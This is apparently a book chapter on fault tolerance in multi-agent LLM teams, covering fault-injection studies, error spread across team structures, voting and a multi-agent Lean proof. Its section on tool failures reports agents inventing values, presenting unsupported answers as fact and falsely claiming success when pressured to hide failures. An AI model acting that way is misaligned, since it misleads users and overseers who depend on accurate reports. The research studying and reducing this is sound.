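In the delivery-date team, the reviewer needs the result of Agent-B's tests, in which two of 40 dates failed, but doesn't need the name of the company that made Agent-B's model. If Agent-C stops responding, the program can tell the other agents that Agent-C has stopped, and record the model's name and the original error message in a log that the agents can't read.

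## Lost and damaged messages in 29,000 runs

El Kandoussi's last guideline relies on the other agents to cover for one that fails, but they did so in at most three of his 21 baseline chats. A stronger test needs tasks with checkable results and failures that the researcher controls. In fault injection, an engineer breaks part of a system on purpose and records how the rest responds. Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs.

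### Breaking messages at three points

In these teams, a planner or supervisor gives a worker a job, the worker uses a website or a code repository, and its findings go to another agent for checking. The researchers interfered at three points, which in the delivery-date team would be:

- the request, such as "run the program on these 40 dates"
- the observation, meaning the output that the tester gets back from the program
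- the evidence handoff, in which the tester's report goes to the reviewer

They left the opening instruction alone, because no teamwork starts without it.

The main experiment used six faults. One removed the request. The other five removed the evidence, delayed it past a deadline, deleted part of it, changed its meaning or replaced it with an out-of-date message. The 100 tasks came from five settings: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, software repair and office work. The teams ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B.

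In the sequential topology, the evidence passed from the worker to a verifier and then to the agent that made the final decision. In the hierarchical topology, it went to a supervisor, which checked it and made the final decision. The flat topology was the chain described earlier, with an extra branch from the worker directly to the final agent.

With three repetitions and a version without faults, this came to 18,900 runs. Smaller experiments account for the rest of the 29,000. The planned fault took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those failed.

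That figure averages very different results across team structures. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with faults, sequential teams in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%. Task difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Where a team had succeeded without a fault, adding one made sequential and hierarchical teams fail about 97% of the time and flat teams 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

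Every one of these runs had a fault in a message that the task depended on, so the 80.2% is also not the chance that a system in ordinary use will fail. The scoring was strict enough that, on some tasks, a team with the right answer still failed unless that answer rested on evidence that had reached the team.

### A second path for the evidence

In one task, the team must identify two book titles. If the request to the worker is lost, the worker never looks for the titles, so the extra branch has nothing to carry. If the worker finds the titles but the evidence is lost on its way to the verifier, the final agent still receives the direct copy and can answer.

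The averages follow the same pattern. Flat teams succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than sequential ones when the evidence handoff went missing, and 42.3 points more often when it arrived with altered facts. Their advantage was less than 0.7 points for faults that occurred before the two paths separated.

The experiment favoured the second path because the extra branch always carried a copy made before the fault. The 53.0% therefore measures the value of a backup that stays intact, whereas two paths through the same overloaded server might fail together. A group chat in which every agent reads every message has many backup paths, but if an agent fails before it posts its information, the others have nothing to pass on.

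On the shop's administration pages, the worker made several tool calls in a row, so some teams recovered a lost observation from a later call. Of 110 such runs with DeepSeek in the sequential and hierarchical teams, 82 received the missing table later, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. In 110 matching runs, the fault occurred at the evidence handoff, after the worker had finished browsing. None of these runs made another tool call, and none succeeded.

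A better model rarely made up for information that never arrived. In 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat topology fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching the model fixed 0.2% to 4.5%. Zhou and colleagues changed the model for the whole team, so they didn't test mixed teams, but their result gives little reason to expect a model from another developer to make up for a missing message.

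### Failures without an error message

A failure is easier to repair when something reports it. Zhou and colleagues had full detection records for 8,335 failures, about two thirds of the total, and 20.7% of these were silent. The share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | What the receiver gets | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing | Nothing | 0% |
| Deadline missed | Nothing in time | 0% |
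| Request missing | Nothing | 2.3% |
| Old message repeated | A readable but outdated message | 10.0% |
| Facts altered | A readable message with the wrong content | 26.3% |
| Partly delivered | A readable message with required parts missing | 76.2% |

Damaged messages often passed as normal ones. In one forum task, a message reached the verifier without three required pieces of evidence. The verifier accepted it, and no later step flagged the problem. The final answer happened to be correct, but the run counted as a failure because the verifier should have rejected the message. Similarly, if the reviewer in the delivery-date team approved a correct program after reading half of the test report, the reviewer would be right only by luck.

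The second path mostly removed failures that were easy to notice. In matched cases, silent failures occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs. Flat teams failed much less often overall, so silent failures made up 51.6% of their failures, compared with 18.6% for sequential teams.

The most harmful kind of damage also changed with the task. In flat teams, altered facts caused failure in 3.1% of software repairs and 99.6% of shopping tasks. Missing contents caused failure in 100% of the repairs and 53.0% of the shopping tasks. Designers therefore can't assume that the most dangerous faults in someone else's system will be the most dangerous in their own.

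### Two protections and their limits

The researchers tried two kinds of protection in another 1,098 runs. One resends lost requests and ignores duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and is about the right item, then fetches it again from the source if either check fails.

Resending messages and checking evidence fixed different failures. Of 106 failures without protection, resending alone fixed 67.9% and checking the evidence alone fixed the remaining 32.1%. Together they raised success to 100% for all five faults in this test, which covered a narrow set of tasks. On forum tasks with altered facts, evidence checks raised success from 33.3% to 77.8%, the rate the same teams reached without any fault.

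Fetching the evidence again worked only if the new copy arrived undamaged. The next table gives the number of successful runs out of 18, without and then with both protections:

| Where the fault strikes | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff only | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| Handoff and all replacement deliveries | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Asking the same agent to resend its message doesn't help if the message was wrong when first sent. The checker has to go back to the original source, such as the web page or the program's output.

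Success rates can hide how close a team came to failing. In one of these tests, unprotected flat teams completed every task despite the faults, but an agent accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of the runs. The checks removed those errors. They also added little overhead in normal operation, because the software fetched evidence again only when a check failed. This saved two web requests per run compared with always fetching it twice.

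### Invented results after a tool fails

Agents often get evidence from tools, and they can damage it before sending any message. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions about fictional company records, such as the balance of an account. The model had to call a tool, which never returned a usable answer. In 14.1% of its replies, the model stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for not having one.

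This never happened when the tool returned an error status. When the tool returned "ok" with unusable data, the rate ranged from 3.5% for cut-off responses to 45.3% for values the tool had blacked out.

Agents with more freedom to recover behaved similarly. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents real files, databases and a local web server, then made tools fail in 2,100 runs. Every task had another way to reach the answer. The agents found the right answer in 45.6% of runs and admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%. In the other 17.3%, they presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. They did this in 38.3% of runs with partial data and 15.3% of runs where the system denied permission. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

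Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned, to separate the effect of the data from that of the tool. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. They rarely questioned the partial data, and repeated the call more than once in only 9% of runs after receiving partial or malformed results. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar divide. Five agent configurations passed 86% to 100% of tests on average when tools failed to run properly, but 42% to 52% when tools returned poor data.

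But an error message doesn't guarantee an honest report. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models a failed tool call and asked for a reply to the user. In 22.8% of replies, the models claimed a success they had no evidence for. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 34.0% and the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 6.0%, so newer models weren't more honest by default. For the three larger models, nearly all the false claims came from tasks where the user insisted on a choice between fixed options or asked the model to hide the failure. Without such pressure, the rate was close to zero, which fits Sethi's result. A tester whose report form offers only "pass" and "fail" may be under similar pressure when its test program crashes.

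Giving the model a way to report failure worked well in both studies. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin every answer with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and the rate of false answers and excuses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Zhu and colleagues required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, which cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 0.8%. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined gives the model instructions for when a tool fails. Every tool call in both experiments failed, so neither shows how often these formats make a model reject good data.

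A general instruction never to invent missing values helped less. When Kaynar and colleagues gave it to agents, false answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7%. For partial data they didn't fall at all, because an agent can't report a gap that it hasn't noticed. A monitoring system that compared answers with the tools' outputs reduced the overall rate to 10.8%, but for partial data only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The $32,000 would pass such a check because it is the sum of the rows that the agent received. Checking the expected number of rows would expose the error. Sethi and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that software should turn such results into explicit errors before the model reads them.

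### Whether larger models cope better

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, compared two versions of one open model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They took the mix of faults from public discussions of problems with 1,774 tool servers. Across 25 tasks and three agent frameworks, faults reduced the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a greater share of its normal score than the smaller one.

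This is a weak test of whether ability helps, because the two models scored almost the same on these tasks without faults (8.4 and 8.1 on completed runs) and the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a moderate advantage for either. Kaynar and colleagues tested models that differed more in ability, and the results also differed more. DeepSeek-V4 found the right answer in 67.6% of runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 18.9%. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a separate benchmark, found that larger models recover better, but that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with size than general task performance.

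A capable model can find another route if one exists. One existed in every task that Kaynar and colleagues used, but not in most of Zhou and colleagues' sequential teams.

### Why a safe retry is not recovery

The usual response to a lost message is to retry, but some actions are harmful when repeated. Suppose an agent adds a note to a support ticket and crashes before the confirmation arrives. The ticket may end up with two notes if the agent tries again, or none if it assumes success. Engineers prevent duplicates by making the action idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The agent attaches a unique key to the action, and the ticket system ignores any request whose key it has already processed.

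Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested which problems this solves, using a small database in place of the ticket system. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, simpler designs repeated the action in 117, while the full design, which included the keys, never repeated it.

Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step in which the software checks with the target system after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. That total is partly due to a rule in Xu's software, which reports an unfinished action as uncertain instead of sending it again. The uncertainty still matters because the other agents don't know whether the note exists, even though it won't be duplicated.

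Because of this protection, the full design handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as complete only if it could save a record, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The trials reused only 24 basic cases, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates.

### What the designer has to build

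Zhou and colleagues disrupted messages but left the agents running. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) shut down agents at random, which is closer to the failure in El Kandoussi's guideline. All their teams used GPT-4.1-mini. On tasks that involved programming a graphical interface, success fell from 70.5% to 7.4% for MetaGPT, the simulated software company mentioned earlier, and from 72.8% to 48.0% for EvoMAC, a system that revises its own team. A single agent's success fell to 0% because no other agent was left to finish the job. Groups can therefore have some natural tolerance to losing agents, but the amount varies greatly between designs.

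When Lee and colleagues added software that detects a stopped agent and gives its role to a new one, success fell only from 75.3% to 71.1%. Adding the same software to MetaGPT raised its score under these shutdowns from 7.4% to 66.9%. The tolerance came mainly from code around the agents. That code has five jobs:

- Detection has to cover both silence and damaged content. A crashed agent can't announce its own failure, so *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) has agents send regular signals and marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without one, which allows for one lost signal. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), written for teams of Claude Code agents, trusts only a fresh reply to a new message, because a status file may still list a dead agent as active. Damaged content needs its own checks, such as required fields and row counts.
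- Timeouts end the wait for a late answer, but a limit that is too short cuts off working agents. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one message in ChatDev by a second, and runs took 59 seconds longer on average. The median was under seven seconds, and ordinary variation between runs may explain much of the difference. The limit should therefore come from many measured runs.
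- Retries suit temporary faults. They can't fix a denied permission, and for actions that change something, the software should first find out whether the earlier attempt worked. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) gives the same advice for any ambiguous response.
- Reassignment requires a record of the work outside the failed agent's conversation. In *HearthNet* (2026), a system for smart homes, a supervising agent uses such a record to sort a failed agent's tasks into confirmed, in progress and blocked. It reissues a task in progress only if another working agent has the necessary ability and permission. Otherwise, the task waits for another attempt or goes to a person.
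- A second information path has to branch off as early as possible and avoid the parts that could take down the first. In the delivery-date team, the reviewer could read the test results directly from the program's log as well as from the tester's report.

Designers often neglect fault tolerance. Only 22.6% of the studies in *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a review of multi-agent systems for programming, considered it. The recovery software can also fail. Lee and colleagues assume that their monitors and the agent that appoints replacements never stop running, so a designer who copies their system still needs a way to restart these components if they fail.

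## How wrong outputs spread in 260 configurations

Retries and restarts help when a fault interrupts the work, but not when an agent runs normally and produces a wrong answer. Whether the other agents catch the mistake may depend on how the team is organised. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT studied this by comparing a single agent with the independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams described at the start.

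Each of the study's 260 configurations is one model in one of five arrangements on one benchmark. The models are from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly from 2025, and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams usually had three workers, plus a supervisor where the design called for one. Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts.

### One design, opposite results

The first four benchmarks cover financial analysis (Finance-Agent), finding facts across many web pages (BrowseComp-Plus), office tasks such as email and scheduling (Workbench), and crafting items in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft). The team columns give the change relative to the single agent's score, averaged over the models:

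| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | Not stated |
| Workbench | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.7% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.4% | −41.4% | −39.0% |

The −70.0% is a relative drop, from 56.8% to 17.0%. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether the work can be divided. For a finance question, one agent can study revenue while others study costs and competitors. In PlanCraft, every step changes the inventory that the next step uses, so three agents can divide little of the work and have to exchange a lot of information.

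The study was meant to give every arrangement the same token budget, but its efficiency figures suggest otherwise. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralized teams 27.7. Their average success rates were almost the same (46.6% and 46.3%), yet single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra computing, while the losses in PlanCraft happened despite it.

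### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues conclude that using a team helps little or hurts once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. They later added two benchmarks, for software repair and command-line work, that can be used to check this conclusion. The single agent scored 45% or more in nine of the 18 listed pairings of model and benchmark, and in all nine the average of the four teams was lower. In the other nine, the teams' average was higher than the single agent's score six times.

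Chance probably explains part of this pattern. Each benchmark had only 20 tasks, so a score could easily be off by 20 points. If a single agent scores high by luck, the teams look worse by comparison, and if it scores low by luck, they look better.

The statistical support for the ceiling is also weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust finding and cite p = 0.004, from a test that allows for results on the same benchmark being related. But that p-value is for the single agent's score, which mostly reflects how hard the task is, as a predictor of success. The ceiling is a different term in their equation, the interaction between that score and the number of agents, and its p-value in the same test is 0.105. Workbench is also an exception to the ceiling, since the single agent scored 62.9% and the decentralized team scored 66.4%.

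The 45% figure is a rough marker at best, but the direction of the effect is plausible. When a single agent is already strong, adding more agents has less to offer, while the coordination overhead remains. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang describes an even larger penalty, with the best coding agents losing nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Yang blames poor coordination rather than poor coding.

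Larger teams don't necessarily help either. When Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) puts the most efficient team size for building web applications at about eight agents, because tokens per agent were lowest at that size. But the buyer pays for total tokens, which rose with every increase in team size.

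### The penalty for many tools

The scores above don't clearly support the study's other well-known rule, that teams do worst on tasks with many tools because each agent has less room left for using them. Three of the four teams scored within 6% of the single agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while every team scored at least 39% below it on PlanCraft, which has four.

The regression evidence is no stronger. The interaction between efficiency and number of tools has p = 0.002 in the ordinary analysis, but p = 0.205 when the test allows for related results. An earlier version of the paper illustrates the rule with a 16-tool task, but its arithmetic gives the single agent a penalty of 2.46 and the hybrid team one of 0.39, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes. Kim and colleagues now describe the tool penalty as a directional pattern.

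### What "17.2 times" measures

In the study, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while central checking limited this to 4.4. Kim and colleagues described error amplification in a January 2026 blog post as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

The experiment didn't measure that, because nobody planted a mistake and followed it. Earlier versions defined error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

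A = E_team / E_single

Under this definition, 17.2 is impossible. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so a team that failed at everything would have a ratio of only 1/0.534, or 1.87. The latest version calls the old figures "trace-level" amplification, derived from the tokens in the record of each run, and defines a separate measure for failed tasks. Applying the formula to the average success rates gives very different numbers:

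| Arrangement | Trace-level figure | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Independent teams failed 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often, and centralized teams failed about as often as one agent. (These averages cover the first four benchmarks.)

The study has better evidence that checking helps. Factual errors were 4.6% more common in independent teams than in single agents, but 22.7% less common on average in the three kinds of team whose agents communicate. Checking was most effective at reducing omissions of information that had come up earlier. The omission rate was 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralized teams and 8.3% in centralized teams, which have a supervisor. The extra channels in hybrid teams led to misread messages and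 conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams.

### A rule for choosing a design

Kim and colleagues combined their measurements into an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate. They fitted it to four fifths of the configurations, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every configuration had been left out once. The cross-validated R² compares the errors with those from always guessing the average success rate ȳ:

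R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the actual success rate and ŷᵢ is the predicted one. Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average success rate gives 0. The equation scores 0.373, so it accounts for 37% of the variance in success rates. Its typical error is √(1 − 0.373), or 79%, of the error from guessing the average, so designers can't use it to work out what success rate to expect.

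Choosing a design requires only ranking the options correctly. The equation identified the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 20% for random choice. The blog post calls these configurations "unseen tasks", which suggests a new kind of work, but the equation had already been fitted to other results from the same benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark instead, the equation predicted success rates poorly.

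It also did badly with newer models on a familiar benchmark. On BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly recommended the hybrid team for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The hybrid team scored six to nine points below the best team in each case, and with GPT-5.2 it scored 39%, compared with 45% for a single agent.

Some results changed when the paper expanded from 180 configurations and four benchmarks to 260 configurations and six benchmarks. The cross-validated R² fell from 0.513 (one abstract gave 0.524) to 0.373, or to 0.413 with a different measure of model ability. The evidence no longer supports the claim that errors spread more in tool-heavy systems, since the coefficient went from −0.097 (p = 0.007) to 0.022 (p = 0.332). The range from +80.8% to −70.0%, the 45% ceiling and the 87% figure did not change.

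A designer is better off copying the method than the equation, which means running one agent on a sample of the real work and then the cheapest team that might improve on it. The team is at a disadvantage if the steps depend on each other, and at a further disadvantage if the single agent already does well.

### Strong and weak models in one team

Kim and colleagues also tried 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all of which combined a strong and a weak model from the same developer. All seven centralized teams scored below a centralized team of only the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average. The only team that combined models from different developers, with Gemini 2.5 Pro supervising GPT-5 workers, did worst, at 17%. The six decentralized mixed teams gained two points on average, which could be due to chance with 100 tasks.

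In all three families, a weak supervisor with strong workers beat a strong supervisor with weak workers, though by only two to five points. This suggests spending on better workers before a better supervisor, at least for web research.

The Claude comparison is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting baseline scores. A Claude Sonnet 3.7 supervisor with Sonnet 4.5 workers scored 42%. One part of the paper reports this as a 31% relative gain over an all-Sonnet-4.5 team, which scored 32%. Another part implies that the all-Sonnet-4.5 team scored 43%, which would make the mixed team one percentage point worse.

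### One faulty agent in three structures

To trace the effect of wrong outputs, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long outdated. Without telling the other agents, the researchers either rewrote the faulty agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages.

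Scores fell by 23.7 points in linear (sequential) systems, 10.5 in flat (group-chat) systems and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. (The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies, apparently left over from an earlier version.) Scores for writing code fell most, by 22.6 points on average, compared with 4.7 for translation.

Only two systems represented each structure, and the systems differed in more than their chains of command. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only programmer. In one of the hierarchical systems, it was one of two debaters, and a judge read both sides. Huang and colleagues attribute the protection to the judge's access to several answers to the same question. If they are right, a supervisor with only one worker would lack that protection, because it would have no rival answer to compare.

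The repairs Huang and colleagues tested support the same conclusion. In one linear system, a faulty programmer agent cut the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3. They then told every agent to challenge what it received and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. The score recovered to 75.0, although the agents still worked in a chain.

Language-model agents caught broken syntax more easily than code that ran but did the wrong thing. A comment marking a bug as fixed could lead all six systems to accept the faulty code below it. Mistakes did more harm when they came from an agent that gives instructions than from one that carries them out. In MetaGPT, the coding score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

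### Central checks and second paths

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose flat teams did far better than hierarchical ones when messages went missing. Part of the conflict comes from terminology, since the team they called flat was a chain with a spare branch. Their supervisor also received evidence through a single channel, while the judge in Huang and colleagues' debates received competing answers.

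The rest comes from the kind of fault. As a first approximation, central checking helps against wrong content and an extra path helps against missing content. But Zhou and colleagues' extra path also helped when facts changed on the way, so what matters is whether the content was wrong before the paths divided:

| Fault | Supervisor that checks | Second path to the agent that decides |
|---|---|---|
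| Evidence never arrives | Can notice the gap, but needs a way to fetch the evidence again | Helps if it branches off before the loss |
| Evidence changes on the way | Helps if the supervisor can consult the source | Helps if the second copy is intact and the agent uses it |
| The worker's own result is wrong | Helps if there is a rival answer or a test | Doesn't help, because both copies contain the mistake |
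| The supervisor is wrong | Doesn't help | Helps only if another agent can overrule the supervisor |

The last row is an inference from the damage that faulty agents did when they gave the instructions, since neither study let a team overrule its supervisor.

In the delivery-date team, giving the reviewer direct access to the program's log won't help if the writer has treated Christmas Day as a working day, because the log will contain the wrong date too. To catch this error, the reviewer needs a source that doesn't come from the writer, such as the shop's calendar.

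## Voting and machine checking as planned redundancy

El Kandoussi's guideline on failure leaves fault tolerance to the agents. A designer can instead assume from the start that some outputs will be wrong and plan extra work to remove them. In the delivery-date team, a check against the shop's calendar guards against one known risk. To cover a whole task, the designer can use voting on every small step or run every step through a program that checks whether it is correct.

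### A million moves without a mistake

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number of disks grew.

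Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk version without a wrong move. They called a model separately for each move. Each prompt contained the rules, a solving procedure, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The prompt left out all earlier moves, so it stayed short however long the game went on.

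For every move, the software collected answers from copies of the same model until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. A contest that the right answer wins has k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong in that sequence gives a contest that the wrong answer wins, and the original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every sequence, so the chance that the vote settles on the right move is

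1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of a perfect game is this number raised to the power 1,048,575. With p = 0.99, it changes abruptly with k:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect game | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

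Raising the required lead, k, from 3 to 4 takes a third more votes and makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

The method depends on cutting the task into very small pieces. If each agent made 1,000 moves before a vote, two agents would rarely produce the same correct list. That design would cost about 17,000 times as much as voting on single moves, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula with p = 0.99 and a target of 95% for the whole game.

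### Choosing the model and discarding bad answers

Meyerson and colleagues first measured error rates on a random sample of moves, then estimated what the full game would cost with each model. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1-nano was cheapest per token, but GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected total among the closed models, saving thousands of dollars. The small open model gpt-oss-20B would have been even cheaper, but the team rejected it because its hosting service was less reliable, which matters when a game takes at least three million calls.

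GPT-4.1-mini got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong when its answers were short. At that rate, a lead of two votes would give only a 35% chance of a perfect game, while the lead of three used in the experiment would give a 99.9% chance.

Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one such answer, the model made an early mistake about which moves were legal, then went over the same reasoning repeatedly until it reached the length limit. The software therefore discarded every answer that passed 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked the model again. An earlier version tried to repair badly formatted answers, but formatting errors were often a sign of faulty reasoning.

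Discarding long answers barely changed the average error rate, because they were rare. It mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such moves in the whole game, but without the strict filter there were many more.

### When the copies share a mistake

The table assumes that every move is equally hard. If only 40% of the votes on a move are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, raising the required lead lowers the right move's chance of winning, which under the formula is 23% with k = 3, 16% with k = 4 and 2% with k = 10. Three such moves in a million would cut the chance of a perfect game to about 1% with k = 3, and raising k would cut it further. They would also be hard to find in advance, since a random sample of 10,000 moves would have only about a 3% chance of including at least one of them.

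One move in the actual game came close to this, taking 18 votes to settle, far more than any other. Disk 2 was on top of the third peg, and the right move was to put it onto disk 13 on the second peg. Many answers instead moved disk 13 onto the third peg, because disk 14, at the bottom of that peg, was mistaken for its top disk.

Luck may have helped here. The sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues print include two wrong candidates with this same illegal move but different resulting positions. The software counted only exact matches, so it split the vote for the illegal move between them. A few lines of code that tested whether a position obeyed the rules would have rejected both.

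The agents were all copies of one model. The team's designers suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models to make such shared errors rarer, but they tested neither idea.

The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. Its procedure is known and was in every prompt, each position contains everything the next agent needs, and a computer can check whether two answers are identical. A short program could solve the puzzle without any language model, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They tested whether models can carry out a plan, and leave open whether models can find the plan or divide up the work. In a preliminary experiment, agents split up multiplication problems themselves and voted on both the splits and the answers. They solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

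### A proof written by dozens of agents

A proof checker removes the need for a vote. In August 2026, copies of an unreleased Claude model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and the agents rewrote the argument in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. The work took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, and produced 13 million lines of code.

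The early attempts failed. Anthropic reported in September that the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Peng also works at Anthropic. The group's laboratory, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

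An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones and add them to the tree. Other agents queried the platform for unproved statements that were ready for work, so they didn't have to reconstruct the project's state from a long chat. Each proof was in its own file and compiled separately, so dozens of agents could work without editing each other's files.

People contributed little to the mathematics. Peng sent occasional short instructions about priorities, such as a request to finish one theorem soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, the only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

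Wrong work could enter in three ways, and the team had a different safeguard for each:

- **A faulty proof.** Lean rejected it, and the statement stayed open.
- **A false statement.** No agent can prove one, but many agents can waste days trying. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. This didn't always succeed at the first attempt. On the last day, a reviewer passed a false lemma after arguing through a case that it should have calculated. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof.
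- **A faulty assembly.** Prove2Me checked statements one at a time, so its "Proved" label didn't guarantee that the pieces fitted together. After the last statement closed, the team recompiled the whole tree outside the platform and checked that no proof depended on itself and that none used an unapproved assumption.

The agents' forecasts were much less reliable than their proofs. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes. Such an error can disrupt a schedule but can't introduce a false theorem into the result.

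### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run without Prove2Me or directions from a researcher. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long.

The instructions about roles were brief. The lead was to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to expect work from the lead and ask when a task was unclear. The instructions about the task were much more exact. They listed 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), each with a one-line description. The team also received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved.

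This head start makes the savings hard to interpret. The August team had to work out the milestones itself and ran on an older model. The result shows that 1,000 agents can finish a job like this with general tools, but not that the new design is three times as efficient.

Each agent had its own virtual machine without internet access, its own branch of the code and a connection to a shared database, where the agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. The agents had separate machines because, when they all shared one computer, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart after running out of memory, disk space or processing power. Finished proofs went to a common branch, where a grader checked them. The software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, with encouragement to continue.

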